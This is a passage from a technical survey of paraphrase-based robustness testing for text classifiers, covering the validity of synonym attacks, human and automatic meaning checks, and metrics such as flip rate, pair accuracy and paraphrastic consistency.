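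Loose constraints are a particular problem for a search because it looks for texts that change the classifier's answer. If some candidates reverse the meaning, a good classifier will change its answer on exactly those, and the search will stop at one of them and record a success even though the classifier was right.

### Human checks of synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues showed people original and attacked reviews and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They set the threshold at an average of 4. TextFooler's rewrites scored 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, the original genetic search, scored 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

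"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until human judges agreed, on average, that the rewrites kept the original meaning, and added a grammar checker as a constraint. Average ratings for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three review datasets. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb reviews, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Some of the lost successes were valid, because strict thresholds also exclude some good paraphrases.

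In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether individual word swaps preserve meaning. For each of four attacks, they showed workers 100 swaps in context, with the changed word highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. Ten workers rated each swap. TextFooler had the highest average rating, 3.47, and 24% of its swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). For BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT, 3% of swaps scored above 5.

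Most attacks change several words, and one bad swap can spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words and q is the share of valid swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes three words has a probability of 0.24³, or 1.4%, of being valid. Over all lengths, the estimates came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so between 96% and 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve the meaning. The formula treats swaps as independent. If good swaps cluster in certain texts, it understates the share of valid attacks, though Hauser and colleagues expect the overall error to run the other way, because readers are less forgiving of several changes at once.

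In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) asked five annotators whether whole texts had similar meanings, and concluded that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded. The table shows their results for TextFooler against RoBERTa classifiers. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of successful attacks that passed the human check.

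| Texts | Attack success | Success after human check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 41.5% | 43% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 39% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 27% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 8% |

"Up to 70%" roughly matches the offensive tweets, but on Yelp reviews the annotators rejected 92%. Each row rests on about 100 annotated pairs.

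All these studies tested whether the meaning was kept, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. *Sappy motorbike* is nonsense, but a reader might still guess the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people classified the sentiment of texts from nine attacks. They gave 71.9% of the attacked texts the original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. So attacks often damage the meaning while leaving the label recognisable, at least for sentiment.

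*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes rewrites made to attack classifiers in a competition. Manual scoring found that only 11% of them preserved the meaning. The paper's own review of a sample found that about half introduced false information. For example, "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". That swap wouldn't change a sentiment label, but it might change a verdict on whether the sentence is true.

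### Why embedding similarity is a poor filter

Many attacks check meaning automatically. A sentence encoder turns the original and the rewrite into vectors, and the program accepts the rewrite if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Herel and colleagues tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, on "This movie is so good". Changing "good" to "bad" gave a similarity of 0.90, and changing it to "tasty" gave 0.89. No threshold can accept the second and reject the first. (A later section explains why embeddings miss such reversals.)

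BAE and BERT-Attack both take their replacements from BERT, but BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. Yet the workers in Hauser and colleagues' study rated BAE's swaps lower (1.85) than BERT-Attack's (2.55). Across all four attacks in the study, people were more likely to accept a swap when its similarity was higher. A threshold can therefore filter out some of the worst rewrites, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are valid.

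The result of a similarity check also depends on which texts it compares. TextFooler compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original, at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

Filtering paraphrases by similarity causes a further problem if the tester later measures similarity in the classifier's hidden states. Sentence encoders and classifiers often learn related representations, so paraphrases that are close together in one will tend to be close together in the other. High original-paraphrase similarity would then partly reflect the filter, and the similarity margin (original-paraphrase similarity minus original-counterfactual similarity) would be too large. The filter also removes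 the most distant paraphrases, and therefore much of the variation needed to test whether distance predicts a changed label. Using a different encoder for the filter reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it.

### Checking equivalence by entailment

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used a stricter automatic check for natural language inference. If each of two sentences entails the other, they are logically equivalent, and an inference model can test that directly. Their procedure was as follows:

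1. Take only the sentence pairs that the tested model labels correctly.
2. Ask another language model, Flan-T5-XL, to rephrase the hypothesis, h.
3. Keep a rewrite h′ only if the tested model predicts that h entails h′ and that h′ entails h. Repeat until there are five rewrites.
4. Put each rewrite in place of h, next to the original premise, and see whether the model's label changes.

Two annotators read 100 of the rewrites and marked 99% as equivalent. Six models fine-tuned on MNLI, including RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa, changed their label for at least one of the five rewrites in 11.5% to 16.8% of MNLI cases, with an average of 12.9%. The average was 16.5% on SNLI and between 41% and 49% on the three rounds of ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset. The models got only 27% to 53% of the original ANLI pairs right, so many of their correct answers there were probably lucky guesses that any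 change in wording could alter.

The 12.9% is the share of hypotheses with at least one flip among their five rewrites, so it is not a flip rate in the sense used here. The flip rate per rewrite could be anywhere from 2.6%, if no hypothesis had more than one flip, to 12.9%, if all five rewrites flipped whenever one did.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that more than half of the changes were to the opposite label. They included every change away from "neutral" in that figure because "neutral" has no opposite. Among MNLI pairs whose correct label was "entailment", 13.4% changed, but only 2.8% changed to "contradiction".

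Using the tested model as its own filter makes inconsistent predictions easy to identify, because the model has already classified h and h′ as equivalent and should give them the same label with the same premise. But each model ends up with a different test set, and the filter excludes paraphrases that the model fails to recognise, which may be the ones it handles worst. The human check can also miss invalid rewrites. If 1% of rewrites are invalid, about 5% of hypotheses have at least one invalid rewrite among their five. This is not negligible compared with 12.9%, although many of those rewrites would leave the correct label unchanged.

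The average cosine distance between the original and rewritten hypotheses was only 0.04 in an embedding space. The distances had almost the same distribution whether or not the label changed, so a similarity filter would have done little to separate the two groups.

### When the rewriter softens the text

Language models tend to produce polite text, which is a problem for anyone testing a toxicity classifier. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about style. The model refused outright in only 232 of about 70,000 cases.

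Ten native speakers with experience in linguistics then classified a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. The table shows how often a paraphrase received the same class as its original.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases in the same class |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

More than half of the taboo sentences became informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. Inconsistent annotation would move some sentences between classes, but it should move about as many up the scale as down. A statistical test rejected inconsistency as the sole explanation (p < 0.0001).

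Bianchi and colleagues had seen a similar effect with an older paraphrasing model, which deleted the word "Savage" from a hostile tweet about Indians. Their classifier labelled far fewer tweets as hateful after they were paraphrased. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of that drop came from tweets becoming less hateful and how much from the classifier missing hateful ones.

A moderation test built this way would contain many paraphrased insults that are no longer insulting. If the classifier changes its label from "toxic" to "allowed", the new label may be correct. The tester can ask for more care in the prompt. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of toxicity labelling, told Claude Sonnet to keep a comment's meaning, "its tone and its level of politeness or rudeness exactly as they are". This instruction is a sensible default, but the tester still has to check whether the model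 followed it.

Another language model may not be a reliable check on whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Ferrara and colleagues asked six small open models to classify the same sentences, and the best agreed with the experts 52% of the time. Several tended to put the paraphrase in the same class as the original, so they would have missed much of the softening.

### Standard definitions and automatic judges

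Studies often use the same name for different edits. One may use "paraphrase" for a few swapped words and another for a full rewrite, which makes their flip rates hard to compare. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, an open-source tool from IBM Research, offers a catalogue of 68 named text changes in 11 families. The definitions most relevant here are:

- **Synonym:** replace content words with WordNet synonyms that suit the sense in context.
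- **Lexical paraphrase:** use different vocabulary but keep the structure.
- **Syntactic paraphrase:** change the grammar, such as clause order or active to passive, but keep the wording.
- **Rule-free paraphrase:** reword freely while preserving the meaning.
- **Round-trip translation:** translate into a chosen language and back. A more distant language gives a stronger paraphrase and more drift.
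- **Register shift:** rewrite in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike style.

A change of register may be a fair paraphrase for topic classification but not for toxicity, so testers can't tell from a method's standard name whether its edits suit a given task. All but the first of these methods also call a language model, whose output can vary between runs. Testers should therefore publish the paraphrases themselves along with the name of the method.

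Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs to measure how well the changes preserved meaning. On average, it accepted 67% of the pairs from changes meant to preserve meaning, against 15% from changes that deliberately altered the content. Formatting changes scored 100% and word-level changes 74%. Tran also recorded edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed, because a judge could get a high score by approving near-copies. The median for rewrites by language models was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so those texts had changed substantially.

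These figures come from only six input texts, and Tran presents them as a demonstration. The judge also accepted at least one doubtful rewrite, in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

*SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial paraphrases for image-segmentation models, found that language-model judges often approve rewrites that are far too long or read like riddles. In response, the researchers wrote a more detailed prompt, accepted only the top score of 5 as valid, and added separate filters. Romanou and colleagues got a much better result, with 99.8% of judged cases keeping all the crucial information. But GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and served as a judge, and the expert annotators focused on typos and similar edits because these seemed most likely to damage meaning.

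### A checking protocol

In the procedure below, automatic checks first filter the paraphrases, and people then decide whether the meaning is kept. The procedure is similar to the one for counterfactual rewrites, except that the label should stay the same.

1. Write down what must survive. For sentiment, this is the opinion and roughly its strength. For moderation, it includes insults, threats and tone.
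2. Produce a fixed number of paraphrases per original without consulting the classifier. Save the prompt, the model version and every output, including refusals.
3. Remove obvious failures automatically, such as refusals, near-copies and texts several times too long. Don't filter by embedding similarity if the study will later measure similarity. If a language model acts as judge, use a different one from the writer, and include some counterfactual rewrites to see whether it rejects them.
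4. Relabel blind, as with counterfactual rewrites, but have several people, ideally five, label each paraphrase. Mix in counterfactual rewrites as well as originals. The originals show how often people disagree with the dataset's labels when nothing has changed, which in the 378-person study was 11% of the time.
5. Keep a paraphrase only if a clear majority chooses the original's label. *Adversarial GLUE* required at least four votes out of five, and only about 10% of its automatically generated attacks survived. Ordinary paraphrases should do far better.
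6. Report agreement between the annotators, both as a raw percentage and as Cohen's κ.
7. Report the discard rate for each method and each label, and give the flip rate both before and after discarding.

If researchers also need to know whether the full meaning survived, they should show both texts together, with the changes highlighted, to a different group of people. Morris and colleagues advise asking whether the changes preserve the meaning rather than whether the texts are similar, because people may call two texts "similar" when they differ by only a few words. Control questions also help. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fitted the sentence. Hauser's team then added an explanation to the instructions and rejected workers who gave strange answers on test pairs such as "sofa"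 and "couch".

Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. It is unstable when nearly every item gets the same answer. Suppose one annotator marks a single pair out of 100 as invalid, and the other marks that pair and one more. They agree on 99% of pairs, but κ is only 0.66. Arakelyan and colleagues report a κ of 0.94 for a check in which 99% of pairs passed, which is surprisingly high for yes-or-no answers on 100 pairs.

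Testers need to break down the discard rate by label because failures are rarely spread evenly. If a rewriter softens most of the severe insults, discarding those paraphrases leaves a test set of mostly mild insults, and the flip rate then mainly describes mild cases. Testers can fix this by writing replacements for the discarded paraphrases, by hand if necessary.

When there are too many paraphrases to relabel, people can check every pair on which the classifier's label changed, plus a random sample of the others, mixed together so that the checkers don't know which is which. The first group shows how many flips are real errors. The second gives an estimate of how many of the remaining pairs are valid. The corrected flip rate is the number of real errors divided by the estimated total number of valid pairs.

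## Scoring the predictions, and what accuracy hides

Once the rewrites have passed their checks, the tester runs the classifier on every text and scores its labels. The usual score is accuracy under perturbation, the share of rewritten texts that the classifier labels correctly. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the rewrites. Both figures are averages over a whole test set, so new errors on some texts can cancel out corrections on others.

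### Harmful and corrective flips

Suppose a sentiment classifier with two labels gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right. The tester writes one paraphrase of each. The classifier mislabels the paraphrases of 60 reviews it had got right, and correctly labels the paraphrases of 50 it had got wrong.

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
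| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, which few developers would worry about. But the classifier changed its label on 60 + 50 = 110 reviews, a flip rate of 11%. (The 110 mislabelled paraphrases are a different set of texts, and the match is a coincidence.)

The 60 changes from right to wrong are harmful flips, and the 50 from wrong to right are corrective flips. If *h* and *c* are their shares of all texts, then in a task with two labels

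accuracy drop = *h* − *c*,

flip rate = *h* + *c*.

The accuracy drop is zero whenever *h* and *c* are equal, however large they are. With more than two labels, a classifier can also switch from one wrong label to another. This raises the flip rate without changing accuracy, so the tester has to count each kind of flip directly.

Corrective flips raise accuracy, but they are still a sign of instability. The original and the paraphrase express the same opinion, so the classifier got the paraphrase right only because of its wording.

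The two figures also differ in precision. With 1,000 pairs, the accuracy drop in this example is 1.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The flip rate is 11.0%, with a margin of about 1.9 points.

### An example from textual entailment

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) presents PaRTE, a test set built from three early entailment competitions. The task is natural language inference with only two labels, entailed or not entailed. A language model paraphrased the sentences, a filter removed paraphrases that shared most of their words with the original, and crowd workers judged the rest for grammar and meaning. The researchers then checked the labels by hand and removed the 52 pairs, out of 1,178, whose labels no longer held, which left 1,126.

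The models changed their answers on 8% to 17% of the pairs. The last two columns of the table follow from the others by the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on paraphrases | Flip rate | Harmful flips | Corrective flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% | 82 | 90 |
| Recurrent network | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% | 96 | 92 |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% | 51 | 56 |
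| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% | 52 | 38 |
| GPT-3 (prompted) | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% | 67 | 47 |

BERT was slightly more accurate on the paraphrases than on the originals, even though it changed 107 answers. GPT-3 was much more accurate than BERT but changed its answers slightly more often.

Wrong answers were less stable than right ones. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its right answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones. This makes it risky to compare the flip rates of models that differ in accuracy. At these rates, RoBERTa would have had about 110 flips if it had made as many mistakes as BERT, close to BERT's 107. RoBERTa's lower flip rate therefore seems to come from making fewer mistakes rather than from handling paraphrases more steadily. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting separate flip rates for originals the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

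BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their predictions 3.6 to 5.0 percentage points more often when both sentences in a pair were paraphrased than when only one was. Only 122 pairs had two paraphrased sentences, so the exact increase is uncertain.

Newer models show the same cancellation. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy barely changed for any model, but each model changed about fifty of its answers.

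### What two accuracies imply about pair accuracy

A counterfactual rewrite should usually change the classifier's prediction. The main score is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both texts correctly. A tester can't calculate it from the separate accuracies on the originals and the rewrites.

Suppose the classifier gets 90% of the originals and 80% of the counterfactual rewrites right. If its errors never fall in the same pair, 10% + 20% = 30% of pairs contain an error, and pair accuracy is 70%. If every mislabelled original has a mislabelled rewrite, only 20% of pairs contain an error, and pair accuracy is 80%. In general, with accuracies A₁ and A₂,

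max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(A₁, A₂).

The middle row of the table assumes that errors on originals and rewrites are independent.

| Pair accuracy | Only original right | Only rewrite right | Both wrong | Same label given to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 26% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

With two labels, a classifier that gives both texts the same label gets exactly one of them right. The last column is therefore the share of edits that did not change the classifier's label. This share can be anywhere from 10% to 30% with the same two accuracies.

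Real classifiers often have a pair accuracy near the bottom of the possible range. If a classifier mislabels a review and gives the rewrite the same label, that label is now correct, so it is seldom wrong on both. On the expert-written contrast sets for film reviews, BERT's accuracies of 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the rewrites imply a minimum pair accuracy of 78.0%, and it got 77.8% of the sets entirely right.

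A tester with full triplets can also report how often the classifier gets all three texts right. In the worked example, it got both the original and the paraphrase right in 84% of cases. If it also gets 80% of the counterfactual rewrites right, it could get all three texts right in 64% to 80% of triplets.

### Consistency across many paraphrases

With several paraphrases of each text, a tester can estimate how much the label depends on wording in general, whereas a single paraphrase shows only whether that rewording changed the label. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) define paraphrastic consistency in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same item both right or both wrong.

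Let *t* be the chance that the classifier is right about a randomly chosen paraphrase of one item. It is right about two such paraphrases with probability *t*² and wrong about both with probability (1 − *t*)². Averaging over items gives

C = E[*t*² + (1 − *t*)²] = 1 − 2E[*t*(1 − *t*)].

Overall accuracy A is the average of *t*, and E[*t*²] = A² + Var(*t*), so

C = 1 − 2A(1 − A) + 2Var(*t*).

Consistency is lowest when *t* is the same for every item, because Var(*t*) is then zero. At an accuracy of 0.8, the minimum is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68. The maximum is 1, which occurs when the classifier gets either all or none of each item's paraphrases right. Srikanth and colleagues give the same lower bound.

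The next table shows three classifiers with 80% accuracy on items that have five paraphrases each.

| Pattern of answers | Consistency | Items with all five right | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of items all right, 20% all wrong | 1.00 | 80% | 0% |
| Half of items all right, half with three of five right | 0.76 | 50% | 75% |
| Four of five right on every item | 0.68 | 0% | 100% |

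The last column comes from splitting the total variance of the right-or-wrong scores, A(1 − A), into two parts. The part due to wording is E[*t*(1 − *t*)], or (1 − C)/2. The rest, Var(*t*), arises because some items are harder than others. In the first row, the classifier gets a fifth of the items wrong however they are worded. In the third, it can classify every item correctly but fails on one wording in five.

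When testers estimate *t* from a small number of paraphrases, the formula gives a slightly high result because it also compares each paraphrase with itself. Multiplying 1 − C by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of paraphrases per item, corrects this. With eight paraphrases, a consistency of 0.90 becomes 0.886.

In tasks with two labels, 1 − C is the expected flip rate between two random paraphrases. With more labels, two different wrong answers count as consistent, so the flip rate can be higher than 1 − C.

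### ParaNLU

To measure consistency, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a set of 1,000 reasoning problems and 7,782 human paraphrases of them. A quarter of the problems ask which of two events better explains a short story. The others ask whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. In one example, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike. The new fact, "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first", makes that conclusion less likely.

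Crowd workers saw the whole problem and could reword freely as long as the situation and the answer stayed the same. They could turn "The man got a discount" into "The man saved 10% with a coupon", even though this adds detail. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase.

Srikanth and colleagues chose equal numbers of easy and difficult problems, spread across the full range of a RoBERTa model's confidence in the correct answer. They then reweighted the results to match an ordinary test set. The table gives the reweighted figures for one of the four sources, and the minimum consistency and wording share calculated from the formulas above.

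| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Minimum possible | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 50.1% | 38% |
| Recurrent network | 60.4% | 74.2% | 52.2% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 73.9% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% | 68.6% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie (prompted) | 51.3% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 24% |

RoBERTa is 9 points more consistent than the bag-of-words model, but wording accounts for the same share of the variance in both, so much of the difference in consistency reflects accuracy. GPT-3 Curie, a small version of GPT-3, was nearly as consistent as RoBERTa, but its accuracy was at chance. On the story problems, the bag-of-words and recurrent models had 100% consistency and about 52% accuracy, a pattern expected from a classifier that always gives the same answer.

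In a fine-tuning experiment, RoBERTa models trained on 5% of the examples or fewer gave the same answer for every item, so their consistency was high but their accuracy was about 50%. With more training examples, accuracy rose and consistency fell. A drop in consistency during training can therefore mean that the classifier has started to tell items apart.

Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 paraphrases from language models and checked them by hand. On three of the four sources, RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human paraphrases, which differed more from the originals in vocabulary, grammar and measured meaning. A flip rate based only on generated paraphrases may therefore underestimate how often predictions change when people do the rewording.

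### Effect sizes and drop rates

To compare results between test sets, researchers often use the performance drop rate, which is one minus the ratio of the score on the rewrites to the score on the original. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with averaging this rate over items. The rate is asymmetric, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875 but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. It is also undefined when the original score is zero and the score on the rewrites is not.

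The second fault is serious when each answer is either right or wrong, because the average leaves out every corrective flip. In the worked example, the drop rate is 1 for 60 reviews, 0 for 890, and undefined for the 50 corrective flips. The average is therefore 60/950, or 6.3%, although accuracy fell by only 1.1% of its original value.

Ackerman and colleagues instead use Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. If *p* is the score on an original and *p*′ the average score on its rewrites, then

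*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*′ − 2 arcsin √*p*.

Dividing by π puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 becomes −0.5, and the opposite rise becomes +0.5. The average of the signed values gives the net gain or loss, and the average of their absolute values gives the average size of the changes, regardless of direction.

With one paraphrase per text, these averages equal the change in accuracy and, for two labels, the flip rate, which are −0.01 and 0.11 in the worked example. Cohen's *h* makes a difference only when there are several rewrites per text, because it then gives extra weight to the first failure. If a classifier was right about the original and fails on one of five paraphrases, the effect is 0.30, compared with a drop in accuracy of 0.20.

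Ackerman and colleagues tested seven language models with typos, changes to case and spacing, paraphrases and, for one dataset, irrelevant passages. The net effects were close to zero, but the absolute effects were larger. On statements that may be abusive towards a social group, the accuracy of IBM's Granite-Instruct fell from 60% to 59%, with a net effect of −0.01 and an absolute effect of 0.10.

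### Sensitivity to single words

Another score tests every word in the vocabulary. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, take the texts that a classifier labels correctly and pair each with every word the classifier knows. They then put that word in place of each word of the text in turn. The score ρ is the share of text-word pairs in which no position changes the label. For a single word w, κ(w) is the share of texts that it can flip (this κ has nothing to do with Cohen's κ), and

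ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

For a BERT classifier, ρ was 90.9% on news articles and 83.8% on film-review sentences. On the reviews, 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 12.4% of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1% of words could flip at least 49.4%. Trying every combination took 115 GPU hours for the reviews and 197 for the news, so Xu and colleagues also propose a faster method that finds most of the flips.

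Classifiers with similar accuracy can have very different values of ρ. On a hate-speech test set, an ordinary BERT classifier had 94.5% accuracy and a ρ of 71.4%. A version trained to resist word changes had 93.7% accuracy and a ρ of 92.5%.

However, correct flips also lower ρ. Replacing "enjoyed" with "hated" in the running example should change the label, so a perfect classifier would score below 100%, while one that always gave the same label would score 100%. A rise in ρ could therefore mean that the classifier has become more robust or that it has stopped responding to words that matter. Pair accuracy on counterfactual rewrites can help distinguish these cases. The per-word values also point to specific cues. In attacks on a news classifier, for example, the word "online" repeatedly changed the predicted label from business to technology.

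### XParaCon

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, scores multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original and one paraphrase each from two language models. Each wording appears with the answer options in eight different orders, so a model has an accuracy for each wording of each question. The score, XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of the three accuracies).

Each additional point means half as much variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 5.16 on mathematics questions corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.028, and Llama-3.1-8B's score of 1.92 corresponds to 0.26. Averaging over eight orderings of the options reduces the effect of option order, which a simple flip rate would mix with the effect of wording.

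Like the other consistency scores, XParaCon gives credit for consistent answers even when they are wrong. Mistral-7B got 34% of the mathematics questions right but scored 2.73, well above Llama-3.1-8B, which got 74% right.

Llama's score is also low partly because of how Choi chose the questions. The dataset includes only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three. This guarantees that Llama will look unstable, so the results can't be used to estimate how often wording matters on ordinary questions.

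### Whether a score survives a change of test set

All these scores describe particular texts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, tested whether a classifier that passes a synonym test on a set of film-review sentences would also pass it on similar sentences. Their method has two steps:

1. Change a few words of a test sentence to make a new, natural sentence. The new sentence may mean something different.
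2. Swap one word of the new sentence for a synonym, and see whether the label changes.

Only the second step has to preserve meaning, because the test compares the new sentence with its own synonym version. One test sentence compared a film to "a bad high school production of Grease". After the search replaced "Grease" with "musicals", swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" changed the label assigned by a classifier trained to resist synonym swaps.

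For one such classifier, a convolutional network, the special training reduced the success rate of a standard synonym attack from 62% of the test sentences to 23%. For a small transformer, the rate fell from 73% to 56%. The two-step search still succeeded almost as often as it did without the training. For both classifiers, it found a vulnerable sentence close to the original for 96% of the test sentences, changing 1.3 words on average for the convolutional network.

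These percentages overstate the practical problem. Like any adversarial attack, the search needed only one failure, so the result doesn't show how common failures are. Some of the synonyms were also doubtful, as "unhealthy" suggests. When people labelled 100 of the successful attacks, the swap left the sentiment unchanged in 71.

A second experiment averages over all the neighbours, or a random sample of them, instead of searching. Zhang and colleagues measured how replacing "actor" with "actress" changed a sentiment classifier's predicted probability of a positive label. The average change was slightly negative on the only two suitable test sentences containing "actor", but positive on 141,780 neighbouring sentences. A tester can check the flip rate in a similar way, by paraphrasing random neighbours of the test texts and seeing whether the rate stays about the same.

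### Rankings that change under perturbation

Developers often use test scores to choose between models, so it matters whether rewording changes the ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after a single type of perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. One swap between two nearly tied models is enough to change a ranking of six, so Tran overstates the result by describing it as a reversal between two models.

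A rank correlation of 1 means the order of the six models did not change, and one swap of neighbours lowers it to 0.94. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt changed the order more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Rankings were more stable when the prompts included worked examples.

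Paraphrasing the questions reversed the ranking of two models even in the averages over six benchmarks. On the original questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.4% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.7%. On freely worded paraphrases, Llama-3.3-70B fell to 65.8% and Llama-3.1-70B rose to 66.8%. Their order also reversed under the other two kinds of paraphrase. A developer choosing between them should treat them as roughly tied.

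Romanou and colleagues split the variance of right and wrong answers as Srikanth and colleagues did. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares cover typos and formatting as well as paraphrases. They are upper limits, because some models give different answers to an identical prompt, and each model answered each version of a question only once, so that randomness is counted as an effect of the changes. Testers of prompted classifiers should therefore send the originals twice and report the flip rate between the two runs next to the flip rate for paraphrases.

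Reasoning before answering helped only a little. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average accuracy loss caused by typos, missing words and extra spaces from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

### What predicted probabilities add

A label changes only when the classifier's scores cross a boundary. Suppose a classifier gives the original horror review a 95% probability of being positive and its paraphrase 55%. This doesn't count as a flip, although a slightly different paraphrase might have produced the wrong label. If the probability falls from 95% to 55% on the counterfactual rewrite instead, the classifier has responded to the edit, but its pair accuracy is the same as if the probability had stayed at 95%.

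Testers who have the probabilities can measure these movements directly. Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a better scale than raw probabilities, which bunch up near 0 and 1. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point but lowers the log odds by 2.3, whereas a fall from 60% to 50% lowers them by only 0.4. The average absolute change in log odds measures how far rewording moves the classifier's predictions. In a task with two labels, the decision boundary is at log odds of zero, and a text's distance from it shows how much further the prediction could move before the label changes.

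Probabilities are harder to obtain from prompted models. Srikanth and colleagues took GPT-3's probabilities for its two label words and rescaled them to add up to 1. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. If a model reasons before it answers, the final probability also depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the tester has to run it many times and count the labels.

Even where probabilities are available, they don't show why a classifier is confident or unsure. Srikanth and colleagues based their measure on right and wrong answers because low confidence may mean either that the wording affected the model or that the model couldn't solve the problem. High confidence may come from a spurious cue.

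A right answer based on a cue can also survive paraphrasing. In one of their experiments, Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on only the new fact from each bowling-type problem, without the conclusion it was supposed to affect. Where such a model guessed the original correctly, it also got 77% to 82% of the paraphrases right, although it couldn't have worked out the answer. (After reweighting, the figures were 54% to 59%, and the researchers concluded that most of the cues had not survived.)

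Pair accuracy is a stronger check, but only for cues that the edit leaves in place. A classifier that relies on "horror" will give both reviews in the running example the same label and fail. One that relies only on "enjoyed" and "hated" will pass, and may then mislabel "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong". *UNMASK* measures how much the probability shifts when a cue is removed. This can detect such reliance before it changes a label, but the tester has to suspect the cue first.

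Probabilities also reflect only the part of the hidden state that the classification head uses. If the head is a single layer and there are two labels, the log odds are

w · z + b,

where z is the pooled hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Any change in z at right angles to w leaves the probability exactly as it was. In the standard BERT model, z has 768 dimensions, and the log odds measure movement along just one direction in that space. Two texts can therefore have identical probabilities and very different hidden states.

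## Measuring hidden-state similarity

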